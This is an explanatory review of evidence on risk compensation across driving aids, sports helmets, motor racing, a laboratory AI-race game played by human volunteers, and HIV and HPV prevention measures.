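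Later crash data weakened the case that antilock brakes were making drivers reckless. An NHTSA analysis by Hertz in 2000, which covered newer cars and antilock systems, found that the brakes now seemed to reduce run-off-road crashes as well as collisions with pedestrians and other moving vehicles, but not side impacts. The only statistically significant increase left in fatal crashes was in rollovers of light trucks and vans, though it was large enough to cancel most of the benefit.

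If drivers had been taking more risks because they had antilock brakes, they had no obvious reason to stop when newer models arrived. Better hardware, drivers learning to keep their foot on the brake pedal, or flaws in the early estimates would each explain the change more easily. The change did not appear everywhere, however. In Australian police data from 1987 to 1998, summarised by Vrolix, cars with antilock brakes had a 36% higher risk of running off the road and no net change in total crashes.

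### The Brookings study

Most economists had tested for compensation using totals for whole cities, states or countries. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston studied individual drivers instead in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Brookings Institution, 2006). They found that safety-conscious people were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, so simply comparing drivers with and without the devices would overstate the benefit. The devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested to the researchers that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

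For antilock brakes, this agrees with the Munich results and the insurance claims. The result for airbags is more surprising. Airbags should reduce injuries in a collision, so if injuries did not fall, collisions must have become more frequent or more violent. Mannering and colleagues found no significant change in collision frequency, so their explanation depends mainly on people crashing at higher speeds. They inferred the faster driving from the lack of a measured benefit, but the benefit may have been too small for their data to show. Their conclusion also fits poorly with the prediction in the Oslo study that drivers respond less to airbags than to antilock brakes.

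### When the car does some of the driving

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car when it comes up behind a slower vehicle. It is an early form of partial automation, in which the car does part of the driving while a person supervises. Drivers can compensate in a new way, by keeping the same speed but being less attentive, as some of the Munich taxi drivers did. A roadside speed gun would not detect this.

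Early adaptive cruise control systems ignored stationary vehicles, because otherwise the car might have braked for objects beside the road. In a 1995 simulator study that Vrolix describes, drivers using adaptive cruise control reacted too late to a stationary queue and hit it more often than drivers without the system. The drivers using it had been told about its limits but seemed to expect it to cope. In another experiment, the system failed to operate, and 4 of 12 drivers hit the car in front.

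Rudin-Brown and Parker measured the loss of attention more directly in 2004. They had 18 people follow a car around a test track and press the brake pedal whenever its brake lights came on. With adaptive cruise control, the drivers responded more slowly, responded within a safe time about a third less often, and kept to their lane less well. The effect on reactions was strongest among drivers who scored high on "sensation seeking", a measure of appetite for thrills.

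These experiments were small and tested moments when the driver had to intervene. A driver who is slow to notice brake lights may still be safer overall if the car usually brakes in time. Only crash records from ordinary roads can show which effect is larger. The best recent evidence comes from *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026), which studied packages of driver assistance that could include automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and warnings about lane departure and blind spots. Its data covered every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018, including those that never crashed.

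To separate the technology's effect from differences between the people who buy it, the researchers compared very similar cars with and without it. They could do this because carmakers introduced the technology at different times in different versions of the same model. For example, the most expensive Acura MDX got driver assistance in 2015 and the middle version in 2018, while the cheapest had none throughout the period. The researchers also checked data on more than 200,000 owners and found that the people who bought these versions before and after the technology arrived differed only slightly in most characteristics.

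| Type of crash | Change when driver assistance was available |
|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes | Down 14% |
| All multi-vehicle crashes | Down 11% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | Down 32% |
| Fatal multi-vehicle crashes | No clear change |

These figures already include the effect of anything drivers did in response, such as texting more. The offset for the first three types of crash was therefore below 1, but working out how far below would require a separate estimate of the engineering effect. The benefit also grew in later model years. One might expect it to shrink if owners were steadily learning to exploit the technology, although carmakers may have improved the systems fast enough to hide such a trend.

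The study is least conclusive about the kind of crash that the simulator drivers had. They ran into a queue, which is a multi-vehicle crash, and for fatal multi-vehicle crashes the result is compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 28% rise. Maheshri and colleagues also measured the combined effect of the whole package. Emergency braking may have prevented some of the crashes that inattention would have caused, so adaptive cruise control could be more dangerous on its own than the combined figures suggest. Their data end in 2018 and do not show how drivers behave when a car both steers and controls its speed for long stretches.

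## Helmets and protective gear in sport

A bicycle helmet protects a rider only when their head hits something, so an ordinary ride gives no sign that it works. By Elvik's reasoning about airbags and brakes, cyclists should therefore compensate for it only a little. Opponents of helmet laws, however, have often argued that helmets make cyclists reckless. Much of the publicity has gone to two studies by Ian Walker, a psychologist at the University of Bath, one of which is about drivers rather than cyclists.

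### Cars passing a helmeted cyclist

For *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (2007), Walker fitted a bicycle with a hidden distance sensor and rode it 320 km through Salisbury and Bristol. Every few kilometres he changed his distance from the edge of the road, or put his helmet on or took it off. The sensor recorded 2,355 overtakes, and drivers came about 8.5 cm closer on average when he wore the helmet. Earlier research had found that drivers think helmeted cyclists are more sensible and predictable, and Walker suggested that this was why they passed closer.

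The driver takes more risk with the cyclist's safety, and the cyclist cannot prevent this by riding carefully. The driver's behaviour is not quite risk compensation, because the helmet does not protect the driver.

Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. After they adjusted for vehicle size, city and distance from the kerb, the difference in passing distance shrank to 5.8 cm. Drivers came closer than one metre, a commonly recommended minimum, in 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result changes with the definition of "close", as the table shows. An odds ratio above 1 means close passes were more common with the helmet.

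| Definition of a close pass | Odds ratio, helmet against no helmet | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33 to 3.11 |
| Under 1 m | 1.13 | 0.76 to 1.68 |
| Under 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| Under 2 m | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

Olivier and Walter also argued that Walker's sample was so large that it had produced a spurious result. This is wrong because a large sample makes small differences easier to detect without making a false positive more likely. The sample was actually too small for the one-metre test. Olivier and Walter themselves calculated that a study would need about 14,000 overtakes to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

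Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that drivers passed an average of 0.23 standard deviations closer when the rider wore a helmet. Both sides therefore accept that the average gap shrank. Whether the change is dangerous is much less certain, because Olivier and Walter found a clear difference only among passes more than two metres away. A bus and a lorry hit Walker during the study, both times while he was wearing the helmet, but the only two recorded passes under half a metre happened when he was bareheaded.

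In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen point out another weakness, which no reanalysis can fix. Walker was the only rider, and he expected a particular result. He might unconsciously have turned his head more often without the helmet, as if about to make a turn, and drivers would then have given him more room. Radun and Lajunen admit that this is speculation. A rider always knows whether he has a helmet on, but using several riders who did not know the hypothesis would have made the result more convincing.

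### Helmets in the laboratory

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) tested whether a helmet makes people bolder even when it cannot protect them. The researchers told 80 people that their eye movements were being tracked, and mounted a fake tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, chosen at random. Each person then inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen. Every pump earned some fictional money, but each balloon was set to burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, and if it burst, the player lost the money from that balloon.

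The helmet group averaged 40 pumps on balloons that did not burst, compared with 31 for the cap group. The helmet group also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire (23.2 against 18.8). Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet had made wearers think of safety unconsciously. If so, people can respond to protection without noticing it, contrary to Hedlund's first condition.

But pumping more was not necessarily reckless. The best stopping point is 64 pumps, and someone who always stopped at 40 would bank about 17% more than someone who always stopped at 31.

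Radun and Lajunen criticised this experiment too. The experimenters knew which group they expected to take more risks, and they spent time with each person adjusting the headgear. The paper does not report where the participants came from. If they were Bath students, they may have heard of the university's well-publicised helmet research and guessed what the helmet was for. Oddly, the helmet also had a larger effect on sensation seeking, supposedly a lasting personality trait, than on the balloon game.

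Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. Players chose 240 times between a gamble on 11 cents or nothing and a less risky gamble with the same average payout. The helmet group did not take more risks in general or score higher on sensation seeking. But they chose the 11-cent gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was, whereas people without helmets tended to avoid it when the alternative was safe. When the alternative was the safest one, a gamble on 6 or 5 cents, the helmet group chose the 11-cent gamble 49% of the time and the others 26%.

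Electrodes on the scalp also picked up weaker theta waves in the helmet group, which Schmidt and colleagues interpret as a sign of less mental control over decisions. Yet the strength of these waves did not predict how many risks a person took, and the helmet group did not report feeling safer. Distracted people might also choose the gamble half the time, and only the helmet group wore a shower cap and a helmet over the electrodes. Schmidt and colleagues doubt that distraction explains the result because the helmet group also rated the safest option less favourably. With 20 people in each group, the pattern could still be due to chance.

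### Putting a helmet on and taking it off

Cyclists' behaviour on the road is better evidence than either game. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether people wearing helmets take more risks. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supporting studies were Walker's, and two of the reviewers, Radun and Olivier, had already published criticisms of them.

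Many of the 18 studies hardly test risk compensation, so counting them all overstates the case against it. One survey found that schoolchildren who did not wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale of smoking, drinking, truancy and bullying. Cautious children are evidently more likely to wear helmets, but the survey cannot show how starting to wear one changes a child's behaviour.

Only three of the studies, all Norwegian, measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill in Oslo. Those who had brought their own helmets rode more slowly without them, while people unused to helmets rode at the same speed either way. A second study, of 27 people, found the same pattern. Both research teams concluded that this was risk compensation, but Esmaeilikia and colleagues classed both studies as not supporting it. The reviewers' conclusion that the strongest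 designs gave no support for risk compensation depends on this classification.

Cyclists who are used to helmets may ride faster with one than without one, even if wearing a helmet never made them speed up. Suppose a cyclist rode at 20 km/h before she bought a helmet and kept to that speed afterwards. Years later, she is so used to the helmet that she feels exposed without it and slows to 18 km/h. An experiment would find that she rides 2 km/h faster with the helmet. It would find the same difference for a cyclist who gradually sped up from 18 to 20 km/h after buying a helmet, which is risk compensation.

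To tell these cases apart, researchers have to watch people who are new to helmets. The newcomers in Oslo did not speed up. The third Norwegian study gave occasional users time to get used to a helmet, and taking it off still did not slow them down. Neither result rules out a change that takes years to appear.

New wearers are also the people a helmet law affects. When New South Wales introduced one, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991. Esmaeilikia and colleagues report that slightly more cyclists obeyed the traffic rules after the law than before it.

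A study in Bordeaux found that men cycled faster with a helmet than without one, but the helmets may not have been the cause. Researchers lent bicycles to 1,798 people and gave about half of them, chosen at random, a free helmet. Roadside cameras then recorded men riding at 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without one, with no such difference among women. The researchers compared people who wore helmets with people who did not, instead of comparing the randomly chosen groups, and helmets appeared in only 3.8% of the observations.

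Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, point out that a cyclist may ride slowly to work without a helmet and wear one for a long, fast ride at the weekend. The study they criticise cannot show that helmets made anyone ride faster, because nobody had measured the riders' speeds before they started wearing them. Of the 20 publications that had cited the study, 15 presented it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admit making the same mistake in an earlier report.

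### Ski helmets

Skiers with helmets seem to go faster. Shealy, Ettlinger and Johnson measured skiers and snowboarders with a radar gun and found that those with helmets averaged 45.8 km/h, compared with 41.0 km/h for those without. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so this difference means about 25% more energy in a crash.

Brunner, Ruedl and colleagues (2015), in *Factors Associated with the Perception of Speed among Recreational Skiers*, found a smaller gap in speed among 416 adults: 49.3 km/h with a helmet and 46.8 km/h without. The difference was not statistically significant once they adjusted for sex, skill and whether skiers called themselves risk-takers. If helmets had made some skiers bolder, and those skiers therefore called themselves risk-takers, this adjustment could hide some risk compensation. Without the adjustment, though, the comparison may only show that faster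 skiers are more likely to choose helmets.

Hagel (2005) avoided part of this problem by studying injuries that a helmet cannot prevent, much as the seat belt researchers counted deaths outside the car. If helmets make skiers reckless, helmet wearers should suffer worse injuries to the rest of the body. The study covered 3,295 skiers and snowboarders at 19 ski areas in Quebec with injuries that did not involve the head or neck. Helmet wearers were no more likely than the others to have a severe injury, or to have been skiing fast, jumping or trying a harder run than usual. Because the study included only injured people, it would not detect an effect that increased minor and severe injuries by the same proportion.

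*Are Risk-Taking and Ski Helmet Use Associated with an ACL Injury* cites figures from Shealy's group showing that head injuries on the slopes fell 62% between the winters of 1995–96 and 2011–12, while helmet use rose from 8% to 84%. Helmets alone could explain this drop only if they prevented about three-quarters of their wearers' head injuries, so other changes may have helped. Even so, an offset near 1 is hard to reconcile with such a large fall.

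Deaths did not follow the same trend. Shealy told GearJunkie, an outdoor equipment site, that the death rate had stayed at around 0.7 per million skier visits. Even without risk compensation, deaths would stay level if helmets gave little protection in the crashes that kill people. The standard test for recreational ski helmets uses a speed of only 22.6 km/h. A crash at the average speed Shealy and colleagues measured for helmeted skiers has about four times as much energy as one at the test speed.

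### Contact sports

A rugby player has more to gain from taking risks than a commuting cyclist does, because tackling harder may win the ball. Soft headgear prevents cuts and grazes, so a hard tackle hurts less, and a player may conclude that the headgear prevents serious injuries too. But it does little against the sudden head movement that causes concussion. Trabelsi, Boukhris and colleagues (2026) report in *What evidence supports primary prevention strategies for sport-related concussion?* that young rugby players who overestimate how well their headgear protects them may play more aggressively and use their heads in tackles.

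Headgear gives so little protection that even slightly rougher play could cancel the benefit. A meta-analysis of randomised trials in rugby and soccer found no significant effect of headgear on concussion, but this could be either because players were rougher or because the headgear never worked.

American football has a similar problem with a much harder helmet, which prevents skull fractures but is less effective at stopping the brain from moving inside the skull. The hard shell also makes it less painful to hit an opponent head first, a technique that endangers the tackler's neck. The reviews that Trabelsi and colleagues examined mostly compare concussion rates between helmet types, with inconsistent results, so they do not show how much helmets encouraged head-first tackling. In ice hockey, face shields prevent cuts and fractures, but the evidence is mixed on whether full or half shields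 affect concussion.

One review found more concussions among players with custom-made mouthguards than among those with standard ones, and suggested that the better fit may have made players overconfident. But players who have already had a concussion may be more willing to pay for a custom guard and more likely to have another concussion.

The evidence is stronger for rules that limit dangerous contact than for equipment. In one meta-analysis, youth ice hockey leagues that restricted body checking, in which a player deliberately drives into an opponent, had 58% fewer concussions, although an earlier meta-analysis found no significant effect. Policy changes in American football, such as less time spent on collisions in training, were associated with a 64% reduction. These numbers are rough, since Trabelsi and colleagues rated all 25 reviews they examined as critically low in quality.

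A ban on checking fits Hedlund's fourth condition because it limits players' freedom to respond to better protection by hitting harder. Rules that allow contact but try to make it gentler have worked less well. When rugby lowered the legal tackle height, players' technique improved, but concussions did not consistently fall.

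## Safety gains under competition, from stock cars to a laboratory AI race

A commuter who drives faster gets home sooner, but saving another minute soon stops being worth any extra danger. A racing driver reaches that point less easily, because a little more speed can gain a position, and the advantage disappears when rivals speed up too. Competition should therefore strengthen what Hedlund called the motive to change, so that drivers use more of any safety gain to go faster.

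### How a race could use up a safety gain

Suppose two evenly matched drivers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can drive cautiously or push hard. Pushing raises a driver's chance of winning by 20 percentage points whatever the other driver does, so it adds 20 to the driver's expected winnings. The table shows what happens when a new car halves the harm each driver can expect.

| | Old car | New car |
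|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if cautious | 10 | 5 |
| Expected harm if pushing | 40 | 20 |
| Extra harm from pushing | 30 | 15 |
| What both drivers do | Stay cautious | Push |
| Harm to each driver | 10 | 20 |
| Each driver's chance of winning | 50% | 50% |

Pushing adds more harm than it is worth in the old car but not in the new one, so both drivers push in the new car. Neither gains an advantage, and each suffers twice as much harm as before, which is an offset of 3. If the new car cut the harm by only a quarter, pushing would still add 22.5 in harm, so both drivers would stay cautious and keep the whole safety gain.

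In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, Hoy and Polborn (2014) studied the general case, in which people's payoffs depend on their own care, other people's care and the safety technology. In their model, technology that makes accidents less harmful always makes people less careful. Because everyone also benefits from other people's care, they can all end up worse off even if the technology is free. Technology that prevents accidents can make people either more or less careful. Better brakes may make it more worthwhile for a driver to pay attention, while rumble strips that alert drowsy drivers make rest breaks seem less necessary.

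Their result also shows how people can amplify one another's responses. In simplified notation, for a small improvement in technology,

change in care = a / (b − c)

where a is the change in the value of taking a little more care, b is how fast that value falls as a person becomes more careful, and c is how much it rises when everyone else becomes more careful. If c is zero, people respond only to the technology. If c is half of b, the response doubles, because each person who takes less care gives the others a reason to do the same.

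But a driver who crashes usually loses the race as well. "If you wreck, you can't win," a former amateur racer objected in a reader comment published by Claims Journal (2007). A better harness protects the driver from injury but doesn't restore the lost place, so racing drivers still have one reason to be careful however safe their cars become.

### Stock car racing

NASCAR, which runs the main American stock car championships, makes safety equipment compulsory, so cautious drivers cannot choose safer cars as they do on ordinary roads. O'Roark adds in *Safety at the racetrack* that officials postpone races when it rains and that there are no drunk drivers on the track.

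Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used NASCAR's race and accident records to test for risk compensation. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, the study covers 1972 to 1993, and a safety improvement means a lower chance that an accident injures the driver. Sobel and Nesbit estimated that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If that means 10% fewer injuries per crash and 2% more crashes, injuries fall by 8.2% instead of 10%, and the offset is 0.18.

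They also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, and found that the five had more accidents as their cars became safer. So the rise did not come only from bolder newcomers. But the five were also getting older, which could have affected how often they crashed.

Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 in *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014). Maness found that a 10% safety improvement made drivers up to 3.8% more reckless, which on the same reading gives an offset of at most 0.34. Maness also estimated that a head and neck restraint called HANS, energy-absorbing walls, and a safer car design called the Car of Tomorrow together led to 3.6% more wrecked cars. If these three major changes halved the chance that a wreck injures the driver, the offset was about 0.04.

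Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major safety rule as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes conditions much as an experimenter might. They found strong evidence that the rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews. This is risk displacement, because the rule protected neither group. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that their data, unlike Sobel and Nesbit's, cover the introduction of HANS.

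The timing makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one device. NASCAR made HANS compulsory in 2001, the year its biggest star, Dale Earnhardt, died in a crash at Daytona. Tracks began replacing their concrete walls in 2002, according to NASCAR's *A legacy of safety*. Earnhardt's death may also have frightened drivers into taking more care. That would hide some compensation at first, and the return to riskier driving as the fear wore off would then look like compensation. Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in 2015 who had raced in the top series when drivers were still dying there.

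### Formula One

The largest estimate comes from Formula One. Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Potter also found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of about 1. Drivers' response was larger when Potter looked only at changes in the chance that an accident would kill the driver.

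An offset that large cannot have lasted. Mastromarco and Runkel, who studied the sport's rule changes, report that one accident in ten was serious or fatal in the 1950s and 1960s, and one in 300 by the time they wrote. Accidents would have had to become 30 times as common to cancel that improvement. Potter's estimate also covers only about a decade of a sport with few competitors, so a moderate rise or fall in casualties would be hard to distinguish from no change.

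### Other explanations for the crashes

Wrecks can increase even when drivers are no more reckless. After a car tore through safety fencing at Talladega in 1987 and badly injured spectators, NASCAR required restrictor plates, which limit engine power, at its two fastest tracks. Top qualifying speeds fell from almost 213 mph to about 187 mph, O'Roark reports, but many drivers blamed the plates for mass crashes, including one in 2001 that eliminated 16 of 43 cars. Cars with similar limited power tend to run close together, so one mistake can wreck many of them. NASCAR introduced the plates during the period that Sobel and Nesbit studied, so a simple before-and-after comparison of wrecks would not separate the plates' effect from risk compensation.

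NASCAR deaths are too rare for researchers to learn much about risk from one season to the next. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006) reported more accidents than five years earlier but fewer injuries, and no deaths in about 3,000 crashes. Even that record is statistically compatible with a true rate of one death per 1,000 crashes. American roads averaged five deaths per 1,000 crashes, so racing crashes were probably less deadly. But this comparison can't show how much of the safety gain drivers offset by taking more risks, because that calculation requires NASCAR's own death rate before the safety changes.

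Some drivers deny thinking about safety at all. Jeff Burton told ABC News that anyone thinking about safety would not be driving at 200 mph. If drivers already go as fast as they can control the car, they have little room to take more risk when the car becomes safer. But the same report says that strong cars and equipment let drivers concentrate on speed instead of safety, which is close to what risk compensation predicts.

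NASCAR also responded to the safer cars. In 2010 it dropped its rules against bump-drafting, in which a driver nudges the car ahead to gain speed, and allowed more engine power at some races. A spokesman told ABC News (*The New NASCAR*, 2010) that drivers could be more aggressive because of the safety work of the previous few years. Audiences had been shrinking, and officials hoped closer racing would bring them back. A researcher who studied only the drivers could mistake the effect of these rule changes for a change in the drivers' own attitude to risk.

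### A laboratory AI race

Racing data cannot show how drivers would have behaved if the same race had been more or less dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) set the danger directly, using a game based on mathematical models of AI races. Of the 471 people they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, 340 completed the experiment.

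Each person represented a company competing with one other player for "technological supremacy". The game's instructions did not mention AI. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

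After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

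The payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han give are enough to calculate what a player would earn on average by making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Safe: you play Safe / Unsafe | Rival always Unsafe: you play Safe / Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 / 109 | 5 / 61 |
| 60% | 59 / 49 | 5 / 27 |
| 90% | 59 / 12 | 5 / 7 |

Always playing Unsafe earns more than always playing Safe against an Unsafe rival at all three risk levels, but against a Safe rival it does so only when the risk is low. A player who expects the other to race therefore has some reason to race too, even at the highest risk level.

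Excluding the first round, players chose Unsafe in 64% of rounds when the maximum risk was 10%, and in 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance to compare 60% with 90%, and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group played Unsafe more often than each of the other groups by about a third of a standard deviation, and both differences were just large enough to be statistically significant.

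The result for the 10% group is less certain, because the researchers added this treatment after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of that group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The differences between treatments were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

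These figures imply very little compensation. If winners chose as players did overall, cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% lowered a winner's chance of a setback from 33.5% to 6.4%. That chance would have fallen to 5.6% if people had played as before, so the offset is about 0.03. But the offset could have reached only 0.16, even if everyone in the 10% group had always played Unsafe. The drop from 90% to 60% is a better test because the offset there could have exceeded 1, and it was about 0.

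Before the race, each person showed their attitude to risk by choosing one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who chose the riskier gambles were not more likely to develop unsafely either.

The other player's behaviour better predicted whether a player would choose Unsafe. In a simple analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The link was weaker, and no longer quite statistically significant, in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

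The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This association was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, leaders were instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

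The experiment cannot show whether competition strengthens risk compensation, because every player had a rival. Testing this would require a second group who faced the same risks and rewards without a rival. No one experienced a safety improvement either, because different people played at each level of risk. A player who had raced at a maximum risk of 90% and then learned that it had fallen to 60% might have responded to the change.

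The players also had less at stake than a company or a state. They could lose only a few pounds and could not harm anyone outside the game, and falling behind fully protected them from the setback. A real developer that fell behind might lose its business and still suffer from a rival's accident. Staff, regulators and voters can also restrain real companies and governments, or press them to go faster. The players knew exactly how dangerous Unsafe development was, whereas an AI developer has to judge how far its systems are aligned.

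## Vaccines, HIV prevention and masks

Unlike the players in the laboratory race, who knew the odds, people who take a vaccine or a preventive drug often know only roughly how well it protects them, and their estimate can change as trial results come in. Doctors and officials have repeatedly worried that these measures would make people feel safer and take more risks.

### The HPV vaccine

Human papillomavirus (HPV) spreads through sex and can cause cervical cancer years later. The vaccine works best when given before a person first has sex, so many countries offer it to girls aged about 11 to 13. Some American parents and religious conservatives feared that it would encourage girls to have sex earlier or with more partners.

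Researchers can test whether HPV vaccination leads to riskier sex by counting infections that the vaccine does not prevent, such as chlamydia, much as Hagel counted injuries that a ski helmet cannot prevent. A Cochrane review, *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes*, concludes with moderate certainty that vaccination "likely does not increase sexual activity".

Single studies can be far less certain. One in the review compared 493 girls vaccinated at 11 or 12 with 905 unvaccinated girls. The vaccinated girls caught chlamydia at 0.68 times the rate of the others, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.06 to 7.71, so the result is compatible with a much lower rate or one nearly eight times as high.

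### Male circumcision

Trials in South Africa, Kenya and Uganda found that circumcision cut men's risk of catching HIV from women by 51 to 60%. Kalichman, Eaton and Pinkerton (2007), in *Circumcision for HIV Prevention*, predicted that men would offset some of this protection by taking more risks. They found it hard to imagine a message that would persuade men both to have the operation and to keep using condoms. They also warned that risk could be displaced onto women. Nobody had shown that circumcision makes a man with HIV less likely to infect women, so if circumcised men with HIV used condoms less often, more women would catch it.

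The men in the trials knew whether they had been circumcised, so researchers could look for risk compensation by comparing the groups. In South Africa, circumcised men reported an average of 7.5 sexual contacts in the later part of the trial, compared with 6.4 for the others. No other measure of behaviour differed significantly, and adjusting for behaviour changed the estimated protection only from 60% to 61%.

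Mattson, Campbell and colleagues questioned 1,309 men from the Kenyan trial in more detail for *Risk Compensation Is Not Associated with Male Circumcision in Kisumu, Kenya* (2008). Over a year, the share with two or more partners in the previous six months fell from 51% to 37% among circumcised men and from 53% to 39% among uncircumcised men. The groups did not differ significantly in an 18-item score of risky behaviour or in new infections with gonorrhoea, chlamydia or trichomoniasis. But after two years of the main trial, circumcised men were more likely than uncircumcised men to report unprotected sex.

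These men had received repeated counselling, and the researchers had told them that the evidence for circumcision was inconclusive. Kalichman and colleagues had already objected that the trials were a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, because they had to provide counselling and free condoms for ethical reasons.

Later studies partly answer this objection. *Association between medical male circumcision and HIV risk compensation among heterosexual men* (Gao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) pooled 27 studies of 99,292 men. Circumcised men had 0.91 times the odds of sex without a condom (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.05) and 1.02 times the odds of having several partners (0.88 to 1.18), relative to the odds among uncircumcised men. Studies conducted after 2007, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began recommending the operation, gave similar results.

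But most of the 27 studies surveyed men only once, and their results varied widely. In those that followed men over time, the odds ratio for sex without a condom rose from 0.95 at six months to 1.12 after two years or more. Chance could explain the rise, but Gao and colleagues suggest the effect of health education may have worn off.

Men would have kept most of the benefit of circumcision even if they had responded by taking substantially more sexual risk. Kalichman and colleagues describe a model by Kahn and others which assumed that circumcised men would take 25% more risk, lowering their protection against HIV from 60% to 50%, an offset of 0.17. Men would have to take two and a half times as much risk for the offset to reach 1. The model did not count the women whom circumcised men with HIV might infect.

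### Why blinded trials cannot detect compensation

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a course of antiviral pills that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. In a French survey cited in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% of the gay and bisexual men who responded said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and another 42% said they might use them less.

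The iPrEx trial enrolled 2,499 men and transgender women in six countries from 2007 to 2009. Some participants took PrEP, others took a placebo, and nobody knew which they had. PrEP cut HIV infections by 44%, and participants in both groups reported less risky sex as the trial went on.

This does not rule out risk compensation among PrEP users. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, explain that the usual comparisons in a placebo-controlled trial cannot measure it. People respond to the protection they think they have, and both groups have the same reasons to think they are protected.

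Suppose a trial tests a pill that prevents 80% of infections, and 100 people in each group would catch HIV if nobody took the pill or changed their behaviour. Everyone knows they might have the real pill, so everyone takes 10% more risk. The placebo group then has 110 infections and the drug group has 22. The trial correctly shows that the pill prevents 80% of infections, but shows no difference in behaviour between the groups.

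Once people know they have the real pill and that it works, they might take 50% more risk. Infections would then fall from 100 to 30 instead of 20, an offset of 0.125. The blinded trial could not have predicted this, because it measures only the engineering effect. Comparing behaviour before and during the trial wouldn't predict it either, because participants are unsure what they are taking and receive regular counselling.

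Marcus, Glidden and colleagues tried to address this in *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (2013) by asking participants which pill they thought they were getting. After 12 weeks, 553 believed they were getting the drug, 223 believed they were getting the placebo and 1,429 did not know. Those who believed they were getting the drug were no more likely to start having receptive anal sex without a condom (risk ratio 0.9, 95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4).

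They had also reported more partners before taking any pills, an average of 12.8 in three months compared with 7.7. A researcher who looked only at their later behaviour could have mistaken this existing difference for risk compensation. But they were only guessing that they had the drug, and nobody yet knew how well it worked.

### PrEP in open use

In the English PROUD trial, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men to start PrEP either immediately or after a year (*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, 2016). Everyone knew which group they were in.

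At one year, 21% of the men who had started PrEP immediately reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of those assigned to wait. More of the immediate group had also caught a bacterial infection such as gonorrhoea (57% against 50%), but they were tested more often. After adjustment for testing, the odds ratio was 1.07 (90% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.46). Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the group that waited, a reduction of 86% that already includes the effect of any risk compensation.

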